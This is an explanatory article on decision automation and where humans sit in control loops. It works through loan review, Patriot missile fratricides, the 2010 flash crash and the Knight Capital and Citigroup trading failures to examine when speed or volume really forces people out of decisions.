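# Decision automation in companies and government: removing people from the control loop

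## Control loops and the places a person can hold in them

Decision automation is the use of machines to make choices that people in an organisation would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim, stop a benefit, sell a share or brake a car. In some companies and public bodies, a program advises a person, who then decides. In others, the program decides and acts, and nobody can approve or stop the decision before it takes effect. Organisations remove people in this way because some decisions come too fast for a person to react and others are too numerous for the staff to check. Whether organisations have any choice about this depends partly on what a person could have done in the process, and at which point.

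Engineers describe such a process as a control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing a situation, choosing an action, acting, and observing the result. The standard example is a thermostat. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses one that keeps an office building within 2°C of 20°C. If its sensor reads 17.5°C, the thermostat compares the reading with its lower bound of 18°C and switches the heating on. The air warms, the sensor takes another reading, and the thermostat eventually switches the heating off. This works only if the heater can supply heat faster than the building loses it. A person set the target but has no part in switching the heating on and off afterwards. An occupant who feels cold can still turn the dial, but at night, when the building is empty, nobody is there to do so.

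A loan decision has the same steps, and a person can take part in each. The lender gathers the application form, payslips and a credit bureau record. A clerk may check that the payslips are genuine, or software may simply read them. The lender then estimates how likely the applicant is to default and compares the estimate with a cut-off. A loan officer can do this, or can overrule a program that does it. Next the lender sends a refusal or pays out the money, which somebody may have to release. Over the following years the lender sees whether the borrower repays, and an analyst can use the results to move the cut-off.

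The loan differs from the thermostat most in how the result is observed. The thermostat's sensor registers the effect of turning the heat on or off within minutes. The lender waits months or years to see whether a borrower repays, and it learns almost nothing about the applicants it turned away, since they never had a loan to repay. It can therefore go on refusing good borrowers for a long time without any signal that something is wrong.

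### In, on and out of the loop

Three common labels describe the person's position. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each decision before it takes effect. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. People are *out of the loop* if none of them can affect an individual decision before it takes effect.

A loan officer who signs every offer is in the loop. An officer who watches offers queue on a screen and can pull one back before it goes out is on the loop. If the program sends the offer as soon as the applicant submits the form, and staff read about it the next morning, they are out of the loop for that offer, though they can still change how the program treats later applicants.

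In the conceptual paper *Automated decision-making*, Ivanov (2022) matches the labels to kinds of decision. Leaving people out of the loop suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions in a well-defined context where a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical stakes need a person in or on the loop. But decisions often mix properties from both groups. Decisions on small loans are frequent and standardised, yet a wrong refusal can leave an applicant without a car and the job that depended on it.

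Being on the loop can also mean having very high responsibility and very little to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had created more and more such jobs over the previous 15 years.

The labels are too coarse as descriptions. The officer who signs every offer counts as "in the loop" whether they have read the original documents or seen only a single score. "On the loop" covers both an officer who has three days to recall an offer and one who has three seconds. The thermostat's label changed when the last occupant left the building, even though the device stayed the same.

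### Levels and functions

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long had a finer scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) defined ten levels for dividing work between operator and computer. Later authors reworded the scale. The table paraphrases its usual form and adds the label each level would receive.

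| Level | What the computer does | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | In |
| 2 | Lists the options | In |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In |
| 6 | Carries it out after a set time unless the person vetoes it | On |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out |
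| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | Out |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Out |

Half the scale counts as "in the loop", and that half ranges from a person who does all the thinking, at level 1, to one who may do none, at level 5. From level 7 upwards, people can't change the individual decision. Those levels differ in how much people learn afterwards, which matters if they hope to correct the next decision.

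The scale gives a whole task one level of automation, but parts of a task can be automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each can have its own level of automation. Suppose one lender's software collects the records and computes a score, an officer decides whether to lend, and the software pays out the money. At a second lender, clerks collect the documents by hand and type them in, a program decides, and the clerks post the letters. The second lender spends far more staff time on each loan, but no person there decides anything, so counting the people involved would wrongly suggest that it leaves more of the decision to people.

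Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters which function is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a study in which thirty people ran a simulated control task, with the work split between person and computer in different ways and the automation failing occasionally. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out actions. When it failed, people who had been relieved of carrying out actions recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but raised performance only slightly.

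Such results may not carry over well to a real control room or claims office. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the criticism that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move away from constrained artificial tasks. The four functions are safer to use for describing a person's place in the loop than for predicting how well the person will do there.

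### One decision, or the rules for all of them

Taking the officer off individual loans is different from taking people out of the choice of cut-off. Chin and colleagues separate setting goals from running the loop, and hold that control exists at several levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. In one of their examples, a delivery company sets a driver's route, and the driver runs a loop of looking, steering and braking. The company still controls its deliveries, even though head office takes no part in that loop.

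A lender can keep the same kind of control with pre-set limits, within which a program may act without a person's approval. The program might lend up to £5,000 on its own, pass larger requests to an officer, and halt if it grants more than 200 loans in an hour. People who set these limits no longer decide every loan, so they lose the chance to notice something about a particular applicant that they did not anticipate when they set the limits.

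Control at the upper level can fail too. Chin and colleagues stress that keeping it requires the ability to *reset* goals as well as set them. Resetting them takes timely information about how things are going. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner had the authority to change the target throughout, but went bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

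Programs that learn can change the rules they use to make decisions. Wiener described draughts-playing machines that used past games to adjust the weights they gave to different features of a position, and that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Similarly, a lender whose model retrains every week on new repayment data has moved part of the rule-making into the machine. People at the lender still make the rules only if someone examines each new version and can reject it before it is used.

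### What makes a place in the loop work

A person has a working place in a control loop if they can tell a wrong decision from a right one and stop the wrong one. If a procedure requires their approval but they have no means of catching a mistake, their place is only formal.

Wiener's essay, published in *Science* in May 1960, is an early explanation of how people can lose effective control of a machine because they are slower than it is. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He disputed the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Over a limited range of tasks, he argued, machines act far faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished, when criticism can no longer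 change the outcome. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner. Through slowness alone, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", much as a driver may see a wall and hit it before managing to stop.

In the essay, Wiener also makes an argument about information, separate from the one about speed. He compares the human controller to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no reliable signals about the position of his limbs. A person with a hand on the off switch faces the same problem if he has no way of knowing when to press it.

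Wiener's essay argues from a car, a factory and the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice rather than from measurements, and its conclusion applies only when the machine's action is irrevocable as well as fast. Machines' actions often don't meet that condition. A lender can withdraw a mistaken refusal a week later, perhaps with little harm to the applicant, but a driver cannot undo a collision. When somebody notices an error and can easily reverse it, slow people can keep a good deal of control over a fast machine. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere in time had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

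Time and information are thus two conditions for a working place. Competence and the authority to refuse complete the list.

Human review requires enough time to check each case (the time budget) and enough staff time to check all of them (the review capacity). A reviewer who receives 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the reviewer can check only 40 files and signs the other 360 without a proper check.

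A reviewer needs information besides the program's own output. A reviewer who sees just a score and a cut-off can only repeat the program's check that the score is above the cut-off.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with having people review a computer's decisions. If an organisation uses the computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, it is unclear by what standard a person should accept or reject its decisions. Some reviewers can still be useful because they have information that the computer lacks. A loan officer may forecast defaults less accurately than the model but know that the employer on an applicant's payslip closed last year.

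A reviewer has authority when their refusals take effect and they can refuse without undue burden. A manager who requires a written justification for every refusal but not for approvals weakens that authority, even if the formal rules stay the same.

Even when all four conditions are met, the person may not act as a check, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without adequate scrutiny (automation bias).

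### The clerk without the file

Suppose a public office uses a program to decide grant applications, and no decision takes effect until a clerk clicks "approve". The clerk sees a reference number and a button, but not the application file, which is kept elsewhere.

The clerk is in the loop by the definition above, since a person must approve each decision, and the arrangement is level 5 on the ten-level scale. The clerk can hold up a decision by declining to click, but has no reason to hold up one application rather than another, so any refusals would fall on sound and unsound decisions alike. The clerk's position resembles the ataxia Wiener described, in which the power to act is intact but the information that should guide it is missing.

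The four functions describe this arrangement more accurately. The program gathers the information, analyses it and decides, and the clerk performs a small part of the acting. The clerk's place in the loop is formal, and would be even if the clerk were an expert with unlimited time.

The clerk's click may still do some good, because a clerk who normally approves 40 applications a day and one morning finds 4,000 waiting may well stop and telephone somebody. A person can therefore oversee the flow of decisions without meaningfully reviewing any single one. The office would then have a supervisor on the loop, who sees the daily total, and should describe the job that way. It should not count each click as a review of the case, especially when an applicant asks who is accountable for a refusal and the record shows the clerk's name.

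Small changes to the case can change whether a person has a working place in the loop. If each decision takes effect at a fixed hour whether or not the clerk has clicked, the clerk can't even delay it, and people are out of the loop however the office describes the procedure. If the office passes every application the clerk leaves unclicked to an officer who reads the file, the clerk's blind refusals become a crude random audit, and the officer has a working place in the loop for those few cases. If the office sends the file along with the button, the clerk has the missing information but, at 400 files a day, only 72 seconds for each.

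## The argument that speed forces people out

An organisation can justify automating decisions by saying that people are too slow, whether a clerk has 400 files to handle in a day or a warship's crew has a single missile to respond to. This is sometimes correct, but it depends on several premises, and a premise may be false, or true only because of something the organisation itself chose.

### The premises

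The argument has three premises:

1. An action helps only if it comes within a certain time, the time budget.
2. A person needs longer than that.
3. The organisation has to perform the task.

It follows that no person can be in the loop, but people may still have some control if they can act before the time budget starts or after it ends. Speed alone also doesn't make the machine's decisions good, since a machine can be fast enough and still be wrong too often to use.

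The second premise compares two quantities. A person has to detect that something is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act, so they can be in the loop only if

detect + understand + decide + act ≤ time budget.

Commander Jeremy Robertson, who captained the US destroyer Carney in the Red Sea, told reporters that his crew had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish against anti-ship ballistic missiles (Navy Times, *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). Suppose (these numbers are invented) that an operator takes two seconds to notice a new track on the screen, eight to understand it, three to decide and one to press the button, for a total of 14 seconds. The operator can approve the launch in time when the crew has 20 seconds but not when it has nine, so the speed argument can hold for one missile but not for another on the same evening.

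Better displays and training also shorten the time people need to understand what they see. A measurement taken with a bad display therefore shows only how slow people are with that display, so anyone who relies on the second premise should be able to say under what conditions they timed people.

### One fast decision, or too many slow ones

The clerk's problem is different. Suppose an office with five reviewers receives 600 cases an hour, and a proper check takes three minutes. Each reviewer can check 20 cases an hour, so the office can check 100. It can either check one case in six properly and let the other five through, or divide the reviewers' time evenly and give each case 30 seconds.

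Even if none of these cases is urgent and every applicant is content to wait a fortnight, the backlog grows by 500 an hour if the office holds each case until somebody has checked it. After an eight-hour day it stands at 4,000, which would take the five reviewers another 40 hours to clear. Holding cases helps only if they arrive unevenly. If 600 arrive between nine and ten o'clock and no more come that day, the same five people finish by three in the afternoon.

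To keep up with a steady flow, the office needs

reviewers = cases per hour × minutes per case ÷ 60,

which here comes to 30. Hiring 25 more people would solve the problem, whereas 25 more people on the Carney would not make any one of them understand a radar track sooner. This is the most useful practical difference between the two pressures. If more staff would fix the problem, the obstacle is volume, and the organisation's claim that people are too slow is really a claim that enough people would cost too much. That may be a perfectly good reason to automate, but others can then ask what the people would cost and compare it with the cost of the errors they would catch.

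*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) builds a general argument on this arithmetic. It considers software development in which AI agents write changes to a program and a person must approve each change. The paper calls the rate at which decisions arrive G and the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them H. While G is below H, reviewers can understand what they approve. When G is far above H, reviewers still approve changes, but they rely on signals that are quick to check, such as a green mark showing that the automated tests passed. The paper calls this ritual review and argues that adding more automated tests makes it worse, because reviewers have more green marks to look at but no more time to read the code.

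The paper is conceptual and has no data. Its arithmetic is hard to dispute, but there is less reason to believe its claim that review collapses abruptly past some ratio of G to H instead of declining gradually. Five reviewers who properly check one case in six still catch errors in that sixth, and if they pick the cases at random, they also learn roughly how often the program is wrong. The argument holds only if every decision needs its own signature and nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole. The paper states both conditions openly, but an organisation can drop either. It can also use automated tests to settle routine cases and send the 100 most doubtful ones each hour to the reviewers, who then have their three minutes for each. The weakness is that the program may not flag its own mistakes as doubtful.

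Short reaction times and high volume can also occur together. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on weapons that select and engage targets on their own, requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to make even one decision. A saturation attack brings more targets at once than the defenders can handle, and because each target is also close, the defenders can't delay responding to any of them.

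### What sets the time budget

Physics limits how much time a driver has to avoid a collision. A vehicle 60 metres from an obstacle reaches it in three seconds at 20 metres per second and in six at 10, and the driver has less time than that to decide because braking takes up part of it. Nobody can arrange for more time once the obstacle is in view. But somebody chose the speed, so even here a person may have determined the available time in advance.

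In trading, competitors determine how much time a firm has to decide. A firm that wants to buy at a good price must act before another firm takes it, and this interval shrinks whenever a competitor installs a faster machine. A firm that slows down alone loses the trade, but an exchange can slow everyone at once, for example by collecting orders and matching them in batches, or by halting the market. The premise that decisions must be made too fast for people can therefore be true for each firm and false for the market as a whole. Even if a firm has no choice, the body that makes the market's rules may be able to slow trading down.

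Other time limits come from promises. If a lender advertises a decision within 60 seconds, its loan officers are too slow, but only because of the advertisement. The lender may have good commercial reasons for the promise, particularly if its competitors make the same one, but an applicant who could easily wait until tomorrow loses little if the lender drops it.

### Acting earlier, acting later, and changing the task

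A person who can't act within the time budget may be able to set limits before it starts. The Department of Defense directive relies on such limits. It requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to break it off or request an operator's input before continuing. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not require a person in the loop, though a four-star general suggested in 2021 that US policy did. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that it may be time to abandon the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" for weapons. It argues that they wrongly imply continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that what matters is the judgement of the person who authorises the weapon's use.

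That fairly describes where much of the judgement lies, but the labels still indicate whether somebody could have stopped a particular launch, which matters to anyone in the weapon's path. Pre-set limits fail when an unforeseen case falls inside them.

People can also reverse a decision later, as a lender can with a mistaken refusal. This does not work when the harm is irreversible, and it may not work for reversible harm if nobody finds the error. An office that lets through 500 unchecked cases an hour will find most of its mistakes only if the people affected complain.

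Slowing the environment works when one authority governs everyone in it, as an exchange governs its traders, but not when rivals won't slow down. Attackers have a strong reason not to, since speed is part of what makes an attack work. Hiring more reviewers works when there are too many decisions for the current staff, but not when a single decision has to be made faster than any person can make it.

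The organisation can also decline the task. A lender, for example, can stop offering instant loans. But declining doesn't work when doing nothing is disastrous, as it would be for a ship facing an incoming missile.

### Missile defence and a veto of seconds

Missile defence is the hard case because most of these replies fail together. The attacker sets the pace, and there is no obvious safe state to fall back on, since holding fire and firing at the wrong target can both kill people, which cannot be undone. People can still choose the operating mode and limits beforehand, and keep the power to veto a launch, though they have only seconds to use it.

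The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows how useful such a veto is. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can also abort the missile in flight.

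Moving from approval to veto gives the operator no extra time to understand the target. A person has to detect, understand and decide before either ordering a launch or cancelling one. If time runs out, the missile stays on the launcher in semi-automatic mode and launches in automatic mode. Choosing a mode therefore means choosing whether to risk missing a real threat or firing at the wrong target when the operator can't keep up.

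Hawley accepts the speed argument for ballistic missiles, because he thinks intercepting them is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step, but he rejects it for aircraft. Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there were likely to be few friendly objects. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded skies. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but attitudes changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

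During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British inquiry into the first loss found that time was not the main obstacle. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide, and had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The system had taken the descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Several things made this mistake likely and hard to catch:

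- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were very broad. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wide picture of the aircraft around them.
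- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

The crew had time to use a veto but little information that would have given them reason to. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The most important errors came earlier, when people set the criteria, planned the training and deployed the battery without its radios.

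After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a human check before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In Hawley's account, this failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He had forgotten, or never knew, that in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. Central Command's inquiry found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Such agreement is poor evidence if all three groups depend on radars that the same interference can mislead.

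An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley disagrees because he thinks the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's own inquiry partly supports his view. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes the inquiry's finding that the system was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

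The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, asked whether Patriot's largely automatic operation had suited the war, though it judged that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two aircraft wrongly destroyed amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%. Had there been 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements, and pausing for a human check would have been much more likely to let a missile through. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, better identification, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

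A limit protects against a machine's mistake only if it doesn't depend on the mistaken judgement. A compromise that let the machine fire by itself at missiles but made it ask a person before firing at aircraft would have saved neither aircraft, because the machine had classified both as missiles. A rule against firing into a corridor would apply however the machine classified the target, though an enemy who learns where the corridor is may use it.

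There is also a serious argument against restricting Patriot. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. He attributes the fact that no more missiles came to luck. If more had come, the restriction could have led to far more than three deaths.

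Putting a person firmly in charge doesn't remove the problem either. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down, though both of its crew survived. The captain made the decision, and investigators called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", Breaking Defense (2025) reports. They also blamed the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology. The data link to the jets, the equipment for telling friend from foe and other systems had been failing for weeks, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Unlike the battery in Kuwait, the Gettysburg's crew had enough information between them to show that the engagement was wrong. The Navy's summary, quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes.

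### A test for claims that speed requires automation

Someone who hears that a decision is too fast for people can ask:

1. How many seconds does each decision allow, and how many decisions arrive per hour? If more staff would solve the problem, the obstacle is cost.
2. Who or what sets the deadline? If the organisation set it, the organisation can move it. If rivals set it, a regulator or an exchange may be able to.
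3. How long does a person need when they have good information and training? If nobody has measured this, the second premise is a guess.
4. Can somebody find and reverse a wrong decision before it does lasting harm? If so, the machine can act first and people can check afterwards.
5. How often do the conditions that justify full automation occur? If they are rare, the organisation needs a reason to run the automatic mode the rest of the time.
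6. What happens if nobody acts in time? If the answer is a delay or a lost sale, the organisation can decline the task or do it more slowly.

The argument that speed forces people out is strongest when a single decision must be made faster than even a well-prepared person can make it, nobody can extend the deadline, and inaction would cause irreversible harm. Even then, it justifies automation only when all three conditions hold, and the people who set the machine's limits must still show that it can tell targets from non-targets.

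## Trading faster than people can act

Competition on stock and futures exchanges has pushed the time available for a decision further below what a person needs than almost anywhere else. Trading firms let programs send orders that no person sees beforehand. Yet in two of the best-documented failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, people had many minutes to stop the automated trading.

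### How a program places an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in one company. A portfolio manager takes that decision, perhaps over several days. Offering all the shares at once would push the price down, so a trader gives the job to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. The trader sets a few parameters, such as a finishing time, a lowest acceptable price and a maximum share of the market's trading volume. The program then repeats these steps until it has sold everything:

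1. It reads the exchange's data feed, which lists the prices and quantities that others are offering.
2. It chooses the size, price and timing of the next child order.
3. The broker's risk software compares the order with pre-set limits and rejects it if it breaks one.
4. A router sends the order to one of several exchanges.
5. The exchange's matching engine pairs it with the best opposite order. Orders at the same price queue by time of arrival.
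6. The exchange reports the trade, and the program updates the number of shares left to sell.

High-frequency trading firms run a similar loop, but they don't start from a customer's order. They use very fast machines to send and cancel large numbers of orders, and they usually hold what they buy only briefly. Many are market makers, firms that constantly quote a price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell. They earn the difference, called the spread. When the price of a related security moves, their programs calculate new quotes and cancel the old ones.

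People still design and test the strategy, set the limits, and monitor positions and error messages during the day. They are out of the loop for any single child order, but on the loop for the day's stream of orders because somebody can switch the program off. How useful that is depends on how much the program can do before anyone notices a fault.

### Races measured in microseconds

An exchange's public records list completed trades but leave out the attempts that came too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) includes those attempts by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the shares of about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. A firm that arrives too late gets a reply that the order it wanted to trade with is gone, or that it failed to cancel its own quote in time. The economists could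 therefore count races, in which at least two firms acted on the same quote at almost the same moment and some succeeded while others failed.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about 537 races a day between trading firms, or roughly one a minute, for the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes about 200 milliseconds to press a button when a lamp comes on, which is at least 20,000 times as long. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

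No display or training could make a person fast enough to compete in such a race. But the average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move), and its outcome mostly determined which firm's machine got the money. The figures come from one exchange in 2015, so they are weak evidence of how long the gaps are today.

### Price jumps shorter than a second

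Speed might matter more to everyone else if it made prices move sharply before people could respond. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) found 18,520 crashes and spikes of this kind in US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up, and fell by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was an upward move that met the same criteria.

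The statistical pattern of these events changed for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. The physicists noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in danger. They inferred that at these timescales the market shifts from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone, with many programs reacting to each other.

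The number of mini flash crashes is less disputed than what they are taken to show. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) traces most of the events it examines to a type of order that lets a trader take shares on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun and colleagues, 2018) finds that in at least 60% of cases a single market order (an order to trade at whatever price is available) caused the largest part of the price change. A big enough order uses up all the shares on offer at the best price, then at the next, and so on through ten levels in a few milliseconds. This doesn't require a second program to react, and a person could have sent the order.

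The two explanations call for different remedies. If a single careless order causes the damage, the broker can prevent it by limiting price or size. If programs reacting to each other cause it, each order may look harmless by itself, and only the exchange can intervene. The later work attributes most of the 18,520 events to single orders, so they are poor evidence that machines have formed a system of their own, though they do show that prices often move before people can respond.

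### 6 May 2010

The best-known fall in prices at machine speed, a much larger one, happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. US share prices dropped several per cent in minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

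At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its execution algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon started selling them on, largely to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The whole order took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, with price and time taken into account.

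By 2.45 almost no buyers were left. Over the next 15 seconds the price fell a further 1.7%. High-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in that time, about half of all volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

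Nobody could have judged the situation and intervened in the last 15 seconds, but a machine paused trading. The pause was too short for a person to work out what had happened, but it gave programs time to place new orders, and the regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased. It's hard to know how much of the recovery the pause caused, because there was no similar market without a pause to compare it with.

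The seller had hours to choose its settings, and a minimum price would have stopped the algorithm, so reaction time doesn't explain how the fall began. The seller may not have been the only cause. The Chicago exchange disputed how much weight the regulators gave this order, and in 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which meant placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel. How much his orders contributed that day is still contested.

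On the same afternoon, many firms also handed control back to people. Their programs stopped automatically when share prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some firms withdrew from the market. Others switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares they traded. With so few real quotes left, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes as low as a cent or as high as $100,000, which market makers had posted without expecting anyone to trade at them. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from earlier prices.

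### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC described the causes in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had written new code for its order router so that the firm could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, which had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In the last days of July, a technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

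When the market opened at 9.30, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started the old function, Power Peg. It was designed to send child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. But Knight had moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so nothing stopped the function. From 212 customer orders it produced about 4 million trades in 154 shares, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

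Staff quickly saw that something was wrong but could not tell where. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so orders now started it there too, and the losses grew.

Disconnecting a router takes seconds and Knight had 45 minutes, so reaction time was not the cause here. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a router error and the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Staff were able to stop the faulty machine but did not know which one it was, and Knight had no written procedure for shutting everything down first and looking for the fault later.

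An automatic limit would have worked without that knowledge. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, creating an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described what followed in its 2024 final notice to Citigroup Global Markets Limited.

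The firm's hard blocks, which refuse an order outright, stopped $255 billion of the basket. Its other limits only raised warnings. A window opened with 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader could dismiss the whole list without scrolling down, and did. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader noticed and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later, after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. Several share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and its two British regulators later fined it almost £62 million.

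The trader was in the loop, had no deadline, and could presumably tell $58 million from $444 billion, but the check failed because of how the warnings were presented. The important message is easy to miss in a list of 711, and a trader who often sees long lists of harmless warnings learns to click them away. The check might have worked if it had shown only the total value and required the trader to retype it.

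Reaction time affected the size of the loss, since the algorithm sold nearly $100 million a minute while staff worked out what was happening. The FCA criticised the firm's monitoring for taking too long to pass on internal alerts. But the original error was made by a person working at human speed. Automated controls stopped more than half the basket, and a person let the rest through.

### Why each firm buys speed

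*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why firms spend so much to trade microseconds faster, even when being faster only determines which firm wins a small prize.

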